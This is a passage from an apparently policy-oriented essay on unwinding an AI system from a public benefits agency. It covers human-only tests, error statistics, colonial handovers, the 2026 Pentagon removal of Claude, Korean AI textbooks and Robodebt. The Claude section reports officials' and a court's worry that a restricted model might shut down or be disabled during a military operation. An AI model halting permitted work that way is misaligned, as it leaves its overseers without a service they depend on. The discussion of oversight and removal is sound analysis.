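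Few unusual cases will turn up by chance, so testers should add some. These could include a forged letter, two applicants with the same name and birthday, or a group of claims that share a bank account. Officials should not be able to tell the test cases from real claims, and the agency has to make sure it never pays them.

In the last test, the AI is unavailable for much longer, along with the supplier's engineers and any other system they run. The test has to last longer than any reserves the office can use to keep going. The agency's payment program, for example, can repeat last month's payments for about 20 days, so a two-week test could succeed even if officials couldn't update any payments. Three months would be safer, especially if the benefit rules change during that time. A minister could keep the power to restart the AI if people were going without money, but the office should have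 no way to use it.

### When officials and the AI disagree

When the AI and the official disagree in a parallel run, either or both could be wrong, so experienced officers who have not worked on the claim should review it. They would see the documents and the two decisions, with the decisions in random order and not marked as the AI's or the official's. If the reviewers cannot agree or facts are missing, the agency can contact the claimant or an employer. Some claims will have two defensible answers, which suggests that the rules need to be clearer.

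The reviewers should also check some of the claims on which the official and the AI agree, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 3,000 claims. Reviewers find that the official was wrong on 60, the AI on 70, and either answer was acceptable on 20. They also check 300 of the 2,850 agreements and find six in which both were wrong, which suggests about 57 shared errors among all the agreements.

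The officials therefore made about 117 mistakes, or 3.9 percent, and the AI about 127, or 4.2 percent. That difference is too small to show that either is better. If the agency had treated the AI as correct, it would have recorded 150 mistakes by officials and none by the AI.

The agency can also use the test to find which types of claim officials tend to get wrong. If the AI is usually right about one of those types, the agency can train officials on it or write an ordinary program to help them. The pass mark should depend on how much harm the officials' errors do, not on whether officials match the AI.

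### How many clean cases are enough

Most mistakes in benefit claims are small, but a few are serious, such as wrongly leaving a family with no income. Even if the agency tests its officials and finds no serious errors, the risk of one is not zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point to surgeons who reported no complications, and gave a simple rule for finding an upper limit for the risk.

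If serious errors happen at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance would be only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the new operators handle 300 test cases without a serious error, their serious-error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten serious errors a day in an agency that decides 10,000 claims a day.

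For this purpose, reviewers have to check all 3,000 cases properly, including those where the official and the AI agreed. At two hours per case, this would take the 17 investigators in the agency's fraud-checking plan about three months.

A good service can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate of serious errors were 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing at least one serious error in a test of 3,000 cases. With one error, the agency would need about 4,750 cases to support the same limit. It should decide before the test whether it will extend the sample, because otherwise it could keep testing until it had a lucky run.

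The cases also need to be independent. An official who has misunderstood a rule may make the same error many times, so 3,000 cases from a few people in one quiet week are worth much less than they seem. If each official decides m cases and the correlation between errors by the same official is ρ, the sample is worth roughly:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 30 officials decide 100 cases each, a correlation of 0.01 between decisions by the same official makes the 3,000 cases equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones. The agency should use more officials, with fewer cases each, and spread the test over different offices and months.

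The rule of 3/n is a poor way to compare two operators. Suppose the AI had handled 300,000 cases without a serious error and officials had handled 3,000. The AI's upper limit would be a hundred times lower, but only because it had been tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that adding several limits together gives too pessimistic a total. If a claim passes through five functions, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000, the limits add up to 1 in 200. Following 3,000 claims from intake to payment without a serious error would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole process.

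An upper limit on the error rate is higher than the best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining test results with what people already know, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. If the agency treated an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 as the expected error rate when deciding how fast to hand over, it might keep a harmful AI for too long.

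### Disasters too rare to test

Counting error-free cases does not work for very rare errors. To show that an error happens less than once in a million claims, the agency would need 3 million claims without one. That is 300 working days of claims from the entire country, so the handover would have to be complete before the test could finish.

Some disasters would affect everyone at once, such as a damaged payment file that left the whole country unpaid. For these, thousands of claims processed on the same day count as only one trial. Showing that such a disaster happens less than once in ten years would take about 30 years without one, and by then the staff, rules and software would all have changed.

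The agency has to study how a disaster could happen and test the separate steps that would lead to it. Staff can practise restoring the payment file from a backup, or working with a third of their colleagues absent. The agency can also limit the damage in advance, for example by setting the payment program to require a second official's approval before stopping more than 500 people's payments in a day.

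## Recovering the records and completing the removal

Officials who have passed these tests can run the service without the AI, but they still need what it leaves behind, especially people's case records. The agency also has to confirm that the AI has been completely removed. Some outgoing operators leave their successors as little as possible, as France did when Guinea became independent in 1958.

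### What France took from Guinea

On 28 September 1958 Guinea voted overwhelmingly against a new French constitution, the only French territory in West Africa to do so, and became independent four days later. The historian Elizabeth Schmidt, quoted by the University of Zurich, writes that France retaliated by withdrawing civil servants, ending aid and agreements on trade and development, and taking government files. Departing officials also sabotaged what they could not carry away.

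Historians do not dispute that withdrawing staff and aid was French policy. The number of missing files is harder to establish, because the lists of what the offices once held may have disappeared too. The extent of the sabotage is least certain. Popular accounts of officials ripping out telephones and removing light bulbs rely heavily on press reports and memories. Such things probably happened in some offices, but nobody knows how many.

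Guinea's new government survived with help from other countries. Ghana offered a loan of £10 million within two months, and the Soviet Union and its allies sent equipment and advisers. A former French secret service officer later described how the service tried to undermine Guinea's new currency, introduced in 1960, with forged banknotes. The University of Zurich calls the break in administration a heavy burden for the new state. It is unclear exactly how much damage the break did, because President Sékou Touré's government also took over much of the economy and imprisoned many educated critics, which would have weakened the administration anyway.

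Each thing that France withdrew has a rough equivalent in an AI-managed institution.

| Lost in Guinea | Equivalent with AI | What the agency should hold before the AI leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Decision logs and case data | Every case in a format that ordinary software can open, with the documents, the outcome, the reason and the version of the AI that decided it |
| Staff and their working knowledge | The rules the AI applied in practice | A written description, checked against the AI's actual decisions |
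| Equipment | Interfaces, meaning the connections to other systems | Technical descriptions, passwords and a tested replacement for each connection |
| Aid | The supplier's engineers and computers | A contract that fixes the price and length of their help during the exit |
| Agreements | Software licences, and data-sharing deals with banks or the tax office | Agreements in the agency's own name |

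### Learning the AI's rules before it leaves

Case files are fairly simple to recover if the contract gives the agency a right to them. The rules that the AI applied in practice are harder to recover, because if the system learned from past cases, they may never have been written down. But the agency can question an AI thousands of times before removing it, which it could not do with a departing official.

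Suppose staff at the invented benefits agency suspect that the AI refuses family benefit above a certain income, although the law sets no limit. They can take one claim, change only the income and see at what income the decision changes. If they halve the range each time, ten attempts are enough to find a cut-off between £0 and £1,000 a week to the nearest pound, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

This works only if there is a single cut-off and the AI answers consistently. A language model may decide the same claim differently each time, so staff would have to repeat each attempt. The cut-off may also depend on other facts, such as the number of children. Running a large sample of old claims through the AI again and keeping its answers would reveal some of these dependencies. Asking the AI to explain its decisions is quicker but less reliable, because its explanation may not match how it made them.

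The agency has to know what rules the AI applied so that it can find the people the AI wrongly refused. It need not adopt those rules, and may be removing the AI because of them. At this agency the AI stored only scores for its older decisions, so officials can reconstruct how it made them only while the same version of the AI is still available.

### Exit rights in current rules

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets out some of the most detailed rights to leave a technology supplier. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For technology that supports an important function, a firm must have a documented exit plan and test it. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The firm must also be able to get its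 data back in an easily accessible format, even if the supplier goes bankrupt.

A benefits agency would have to write similar terms into its own contracts, because the act covers only finance. It should also ask for the rules that the AI applied to its data, which a right to the data does not clearly include. The contract should provide for training staff to do the work as well, because a firm can bring work "in-house" by buying its own software without training anyone.

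American rules are looser. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid depending on one supplier by including contract terms for transferring knowledge and moving data and models elsewhere. The memorandum leaves much of the detail to each agency and does not apply to national security systems. It therefore gave little protection in the best-documented removal of an AI from government so far, which took place mainly at the Pentagon.

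### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude summarised and sorted information, partly through the Maven targeting system, but was not connected to weapons controls.

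In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

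The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argues that the two restrictions left a large grey area and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in one operation, though Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to that use.

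On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. Anthropic was to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered several times to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it wanted another supplier.

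Several civilian agencies acted much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency should take both of these steps before it announces a removal.

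### A deadline that moved

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors the same time to stop using the products on Pentagon work, CBS News reported. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with no workable alternative.

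Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 26 March, however, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's orders but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. A week later Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The new deadline was 29 September. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, a change the judge's ruling may have prompted.

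Different parts of the military moved at different speeds. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. Elsewhere, Claude remained in Maven during the war with Iran while the military waited for a replacement, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) says that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems.

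On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) is a Spanish version of that report. In its summary of the report, the Korean news site iNews24 attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

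The BBC's sources contradicted Michael about Maven, saying Claude had still been running there until shortly before. Both accounts could be true if Maven had offered the new models for months while some of its users or functions still depended on Claude. Michael's figure of 90 percent is also vague, since it could refer to systems, users or tasks. An agency should define what it will count before it sets a deadline for removal.

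### Two courts, two laws

The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The court also doubted that officials saw the company as a threat, because they had kept negotiating with it after the designation.

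On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it shaped how each new version behaved, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the danger that a constrained model might shut down during an operation.

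The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

The appeals court said it did not dispute the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former senior officials supported the request, as Vincent reported later that month. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

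If Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon could lawfully use Claude again, but it would have to rebuild the connections it has spent months removing. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude. The ruling may be legally sound, but the people removing Claude still had to find where it was being used.

### Why the users took longer than the software

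Before another model could replace Claude on a classified network, it had to pass security reviews, and staff had to disconnect Claude from each tool separately. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months. The swap itself takes minutes, according to the magazine, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. Claude sat on top of existing software, so engineers could put another model in its place.

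People who use a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers to check. Much of that knowledge is useless with a different model. Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's, at least at first. Those who had built the most elaborate ways of working with Claude would have the most to relearn.

Kahn's claim in March was a prediction, which could be tested by comparing error rates before and after the change. Michael said in September that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. But he was defending the change, and a popular model is not necessarily accurate. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build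 AI agents, rather than the quality of the new models.

The Pentagon replaced one AI with others, so its experience provides evidence about removal and deadlines, but little about returning work to people. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Having several suppliers does make it easier to drop one, but it doesn't help staff work without AI.

The Pentagon's removal took more than seven months, even though it had several capable replacements and a supplier that had offered to help. The benefits agency should expect the technical work alone to take at least that long if its AI is as widely embedded, and should start that work before its caseworkers are ready.

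### Proving that the AI has gone

The Pentagon set up an official website for reporting compliance. Such reports are a reasonable start, but people can report only the uses they know about. The proposed checklist below draws on the Pentagon case.

| Where the AI may remain | How to look for it | Evidence that it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the official inventory | Compare the inventory with invoices, user accounts and network traffic | A named official signs for each system, and an outside auditor checks a sample |
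| Purchased software with AI embedded in it | Ask each supplier which models its product uses, and record what the product connects to | The product still works with those connections blocked |
| Contractors and their subcontractors | Ask which tools they use on the agency's work | Written confirmation, spot checks and a public list of exceptions |
| Staff workarounds | Run anonymous surveys and look for visits to AI websites | Repeated surveys find little use, and staff have adequate tools of their own |
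| Unfinished instructions | Search for payments, refusals and fraud warnings that the AI has queued | An official has approved or cancelled each one |
| Copies and case data at the supplier | List backups, test versions and stored claims | The supplier certifies deletion and lets an auditor inspect |

Removal is especially difficult for contractors. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes an expert who thought most vendors would struggle to certify that their whole supply chain was free of Anthropic. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

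The agency should decide in advance which of the AI's products can stay. A program that an AI helped to write can stay if officials can read and change it, because the AI is no longer making decisions. But if caseworkers still use a stored fraud score to choose whom to investigate, the AI's judgement continues to affect people after the software is removed.

Two search teams can help estimate how many uses remain undiscovered. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first team finds 40 uses of the AI and the second, working separately, finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent, so its 30 finds are probably about 60 percent of the total:

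40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the two teams have found 46 uses, so about four are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, since both teams would often overlook the same uses.

The agency can find some of the remaining dependencies by blocking every connection to the AI and seeing what stops working. The three-month test without the AI can also serve this purpose, but it could miss a program that runs only at the end of the tax year. The agency should therefore keep the block in place for a full year before deleting anything.

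Staff workarounds need a different approach. The Department of Homeland Security planned to use firewalls to keep its staff off Anthropic's tools, but a firewall doesn't block access from a personal phone. A caseworker with 40 files to finish might be tempted to paste a claimant's medical history into a private account. Punishing people for this would mostly teach them to hide it. The agency should find out which task led them to do it, then provide a simpler form or an ordinary program for that task.

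### Deleting the system or keeping it in reserve

Deletion should come last because nobody can undo it, as the benefits agency has already learned from its old fraud rules.

Keeping the AI in reserve makes sense while the human service might still fail. If q is the chance that the agency will need the AI in the coming year, S is what a restart would save, and k is the yearly cost of keeping it secure and up to date, the reserve is worth keeping when:

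qS > k

Suppose that in the first year the chance q is 5 percent, the saving S is £40 million and the cost k is £1 million. The reserve is then worth £2 million, twice what it costs. By the third year, experienced caseworkers might have reduced the chance to 1 percent and the saving to £20 million. The reserve would then be worth £200,000, less than it costs, so the agency should give it up. It may want to do this earlier if managers keep asking to switch the AI on whenever the queue grows.

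An AI that an attacker has tampered with is no use as a reserve, but investigators may still need an offline copy to find out which decisions the attacker changed.

People may also appeal against an AI's decisions years after the AI has been removed. An independent body, such as a national archive, could keep a sealed copy of the AI that can repeat old decisions but has no connection to current claims. If the AI runs only on the supplier's computers, the agency may be unable to obtain a copy. The agency would then depend on its decision logs and the answers it collected before the removal, unless the contract requires the supplier to keep the old version available until the appeal period ends. The archive should also have an end date, because it would hold the medical and financial details of millions of people.

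## Keeping the handover legitimate

A plan can pass every technical test and still fail because people do not accept it. Claimants may distrust the new officials, experienced staff may leave, and a court or a new government may stop the handover halfway. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not guarantee legitimacy. Social media companies, for example, made it far easier to publish and organise, but many users still questioned the companies' right to set the rules for public speech.

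*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that an AI system's only legitimacy comes from the institution using it, and that a failure of the AI can discredit the institution too. Officials who take over from a failed AI may therefore face distrust they did not earn. They may also be distrusted if the public cannot see that anything has changed, as Belgian officers were in the Congo in 1960.

### The Congo's first two weeks

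The Belgian Congo had little time to prepare for independence. In January 1959 riots broke out in the capital, Léopoldville, after the colonial government banned a political meeting. A year later Belgian and Congolese leaders met in Brussels and set independence for 30 June 1960, just over four months after their conference ended. They left the form of the new state unclear, according to the Royal Museum for Central Africa's *Indépendance ! Congolese Tell Their Stories of 50 Years of Independence* (2010).

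Hardly any Congolese had held a senior post. Owen Roberts, an American consular officer there at the time, recalled that the country had about fifteen university graduates, perhaps one or two of them in its civil service. He was speaking three decades later, in an interview in ADST's collection of American diplomats' memories. The colonial administration had deliberately held back the growth of an educated middle class, on the principle "no elite, no problems". In the army, the Force Publique, no Congolese soldier could rise above warrant officer, although some had recently begun officer training in Belgium.

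Belgium intended its own people to stay. At the first conference, the Congolese delegates proposed that Belgian civil servants who remained should become advisers and technicians, take Congolese nationality and have the same status as Congolese staff. Belgium got better terms that spring at a second conference, on the economy. The main Congolese leaders were campaigning for elections and sent students in their place. Belgium secured agreement that its civil servants would keep their jobs, and it kept two military bases. Belgian officers also continued to command the army.

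Their commander, General Janssens, summed up the arrangement as "After independence = before independence". On 4 July, soldiers at two camps signed a petition demanding Congolese officers, and the next day they mutinied, according to the Royal Museum for Central Africa's *The Congo Crisis*. Keesing's Record of World Events (1960) reports that soldiers in the capital began meeting that night after learning that the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, had decided to appoint Belgian officers to his staff. They were also angry about their pay, especially compared with that of the new ministers.

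Lumumba promised to promote every soldier by one rank, and his government removed Janssens. On 8 July it agreed that the army would have a Congolese commander and officers, and that any remaining Belgian officers would be civilian advisers. The new commander was a local mayor who had been a sergeant-major in the Second World War. The new chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, had been a sergeant-major in the accounts department.

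By then some mutineers had raped and attacked Europeans, and about 3,000 people had fled across the river to Brazzaville. Belgian troops intervened on 10 July, and the next day the mining province of Katanga declared itself independent with Belgian support. The Congolese government appealed to the United Nations. The first UN soldiers arrived on 15 July, and within two weeks there were more than 10,000. The UN also sent doctors, engineers and other specialists to keep basic services going without the Belgians who had run them.

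### Too little preparation, or too little change?

A lack of trained successors can't directly explain why the mutiny began, although many people blamed the disaster on poor preparation. Alan Lukens, the American consul in Brazzaville, recalled that Africans in the French territories thought the Belgians had been stupid not to train anyone. But on 5 July the Belgian officers were still at their posts, so the army still had their expertise. The soldiers were rebelling against having those officers in command, and at one camp their leader said that some Belgians could stay as advisers.

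Poor preparation better explains why the consequences were so severe. The government had no Congolese officers to promote when it needed them, and few qualified people to replace the civil servants who fled. The two explanations overlap, because the colonial policy that kept Congolese out of senior posts also left the country without successors. A few hundred experienced Congolese officers might have prevented the mutiny as well as limiting the damage.

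A transport workers' strike over an unpaid "independence bonus" and ethnic fighting that had begun before the mutiny also contributed to the crisis, and Belgium's intervention and support for Katanga made it worse. The agreement of 8 July calmed the capital for a while, which suggests that replacing the officers earlier might have helped. But a mutiny broke out in Katanga the following evening, so the concession was either too late or not enough.

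For an institution unwinding its AI, the Congo is a warning that keeping the outgoing operator protects the service only if authority has visibly changed hands. The British officials in Malaysia and the Greek pilots at Suez also fit this pattern, since both groups worked for a government that could dismiss them. Keeping an AI is unlikely to provoke a mutiny, but someone it wrongly refused may see little difference if the same system still sorts new claims and the letters look the same. If the hypothetical benefits agency keeps its AI as an adviser, an official with the power to overrule it should sign each decision from the first day, and the letter should name that official.

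### What people have to accept

A government agency that removes an AI needs consent to the decision, to the process and to a period of worse results. People can agree with the decision and still object to how it is carried out, or accept both and then lose patience when their payments arrive late. Each kind of consent depends on several groups.

| Group | The decision to remove the AI | The process | A period of worse service |
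|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Voters know the reasons and the likely cost before the work starts | Claimants get reasons they can understand and can appeal to a person | The agency publishes expected waits and pays people who cannot afford to wait |
| Staff | They know whether they will have jobs | They help to plan the work, and managers set standards they can meet | They have enough colleagues, and managers do not blame them for delays the plan expected |
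| Courts | A law gives the government the power to remove the AI | Officials keep records and reasons that judges can examine | Waits stay within legal limits, or the legislature changes the limits first |
| Those who gained from the AI | Suppliers and satisfied claimants get a hearing, but no veto | The contract says in advance what the supplier will receive | Claimants used to an answer in minutes get a realistic date instead |

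An election can settle the first column but not the other two. The handover can lose support if the people running it stand to benefit, as Ahmad Chalabi did from Iraq's purge, or if they demand progress that others cannot deliver, as the UN did before Kosovo's riots. Courts may also take longer to rule than the removal itself takes, as they did in the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

Abiri draws on studies in which people were more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities explained them clearly and listened. Where explaining every decision in full is impractical, he suggests short letters in plain language for the important ones and a predictable way to ask for a review. The studies concern how authorities treat people in individual cases, and they don't show that a clear letter will keep someone patient through a third month without money.

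The agency can at least make a promise that people can check. If it decides 10,000 claims a day in the order they arrive, a queue of 100,000 means a wait of ten working days. It could publish the queue's length every week and promise provisional payments to new claimants whenever the queue passes 150,000, a wait of fifteen working days. Claimants would know what to expect, and the agency would have a reason to act before the delay became a scandal.

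### South Korea's AI textbooks

In South Korea, one government introduced an AI system without enough consent, and its successor removed it in much the same way. President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration wanted digital textbooks that used AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. According to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025), it planned to make them compulsory nationwide and set aside at least 533.3 billion won (about $385 million) for them in 2024 alone. Many teachers and parents thought the administration was rushing.

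In December 2024 the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, passed a bill that would have reclassified the AI textbooks as optional teaching materials. The Korea Times (2024) reported that school principals, rather than the education minister, would decide whether to use them. The acting president vetoed the bill, but the ministry later made the textbooks voluntary. They reached classrooms in the first semester of 2025. Pupils, teachers and parents complained of factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and heavier workloads, according to Scroll.in.

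Yoon lost office after his impeachment, and the former opposition came to power. On 4 August 2025 it passed an updated version of the law without support from other parties. The new definition of a textbook covers only printed books and e-books.

About 30 percent of schools were using the AI textbooks at the time, and the law left them without financial support for subscriptions. Some had already secured money for the next semester, but a computer science teacher told Choi using the textbooks in class had become almost impossible. The ministry promised guidance but had no detailed plan for winding down the programme. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*, which summarises a report by the news site Rest of World, says adoption soon fell from 37 percent to under 20 percent.

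Publishers estimated that the industry had invested 800 billion won expecting the textbooks to be compulsory. They had reason to give a high figure, but some later effects are easier to verify. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, reports that several companies cut developers and other staff. In the first three quarters of 2026, Visang Education spent 37.3 percent less on research than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66 percent less. Sales and operating profit had risen at both companies, so they probably made the cuts more because they had lost confidence in government policy than because they were short of money.

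The courts have not helped the publishers so far. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed, without ruling on the merits, a challenge by two publishers to the earlier decision to make the textbooks voluntary, according to Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026). In August it dismissed a separate case about the fees for using the textbooks, according to Park Min-kyung's *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하* (2026).

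This withdrawal is better evidence about consent than about how to rebuild lost skills, because schools still had teachers and printed books. The legislature had the authority to act, and there were real complaints about the textbooks. But one government had promoted the textbooks over strong objections, its opponents removed them alone, and nobody had settled beforehand what schools and suppliers would receive if the policy changed. The benefits agency would be safer if several parties agreed on exit terms before it signed a contract, or at least before the next election.

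### Robodebt and the decisions left behind

Removing a system stops it from making new decisions but leaves the old ones in force. Australia faced this problem with Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments that ran from 2015 to 2019. What went wrong is easier to see because the software followed a simple rule rather than using modern AI.

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six with no income. A year has 26 fortnights, so the software would assign A$1,000 to each, including the 13 on benefits. It would then calculate that the student had undeclared earnings and owed money. The student would have to prove otherwise, perhaps by finding payslips from years before.

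Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would probably need new legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected around A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry helped to reopen the settlement, and in 2025, when the financial consequences had already lasted longer than the scheme, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

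Other governments could face similar claims. *Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that an automated system in Michigan falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns that a court ruling against one decision could cast doubt on years of others made the same way. It recommends that agencies plan an AI system's retirement while still using it.

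### Reopening old decisions or letting them stand

Governments have good reasons to leave old decisions alone, since people have arranged their lives around them, documents disappear, and officials who recheck old claims have less time for new ones. But a government that lets every decision stand keeps money it owes to people it wrongly refused. If it reopens only the cases of people who ask, it will mostly help those who understand the system and have the energy to challenge it.

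The sensible choice depends on what kind of mistake the AI made. Suppose the benefits agency's AI decided 10 million claims in four years and refused 3 million. If each recheck took half an hour, rechecking all the refusals would occupy the agency's 833 caseworkers for 300 working days, and they could decide no new claims in that time.

The agency could begin by checking a random sample of 1,000 refusals. Suppose 80 are wrong, 60 because the AI applied an income limit to family benefit that the law does not contain and 20 for unrelated reasons. Across all refusals, that suggests about 180,000 unlawful refusals from the income limit and 60,000 wrong refusals for other reasons.

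A search of the records finds 200,000 family benefit refusals above the limit. Roughly nine in ten would be wrong, and rechecking them all would take 67 caseworkers about a year. The agency should reopen them all without waiting for anyone to apply. The other 2.8 million refusals include 60,000 scattered mistakes, so officials would have to check about 47 refusals for every mistake they found. For these, it is more reasonable to write to the people refused, explain the problem and recheck any claim on request, with help for those who struggle with forms.

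The agency will also find mistakes that gave people too much money. Unless they lied, it should usually let them keep it. A family that spent the money in good faith should not have to repay it because the agency's software was wrong, and new demands for repayment would remind people of the system they had just escaped. A separate team with its own budget should handle the reopened claims so that new claimants do not wait longer because of old errors.

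### Legitimacy laundering

Sahoo warns that letting people appeal, an obvious way to make an automated service more accountable, can backfire through "legitimacy laundering". In Sahoo's scenario, a hypothetical future with much more capable AI, an institution sets up a formal appeal process in which the reviewers are also AI systems. Almost no appeals succeed, but the institution appears to take objections seriously, which makes it easier to hand even more decisions to AI. Sahoo offers no evidence that this has happened.

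Present systems raise similar worries. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) discuss how people can use automated systems to obscure their own responsibility. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes "value laundering", in which an agency hides a political choice in a technical setting. The benefits agency makes a political choice when it decides how many eligible people it is willing to refuse in order to stop one fraud, and a minister should have to defend that choice in public.

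Robodebt comes close to a real example. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the government did not appeal them to a level where the decisions would have become public. The scheme continued for two more years. People who appealed could win, but everyone else kept receiving the same demands.

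This is a weak reason to abolish appeals, which at least helped the people who won. According to Régis and colleagues, only 35 countries have rules that offer redress to people harmed by a government's AI. They recommend the approach of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a person can object to an automated decision and have a human reconsider it from the beginning, without being worse off for asking. Australia's system lacked a duty to act on the results of appeals. If several people win on the same ground, the agency should have to change the rule for everyone or explain publicly why it won't.

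A handover to people can also be in name only. Lukens recalled that in the French territories near the Congo, African ministers held office with little power, and each had a Frenchman sitting behind him. An official who approves whatever the AI recommends is in a similar position. So is one who follows a checklist copied from the AI's old rules and has no authority to depart from it.

### How to recognise a hollow handover

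The simplest test is how often officials overrule the AI. Régis and colleagues report that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk score in 95 percent of cases of gender-based violence. That figure alone doesn't prove that the officers had stopped thinking, because the score may usually have been right. The agency should compare the override rate with the AI's error rate. If a blind review finds mistakes in 4.2 percent of the AI's recommendations but officials overrule only 0.1 percent, they are missing about 98 percent of the mistakes even if every override is correct.

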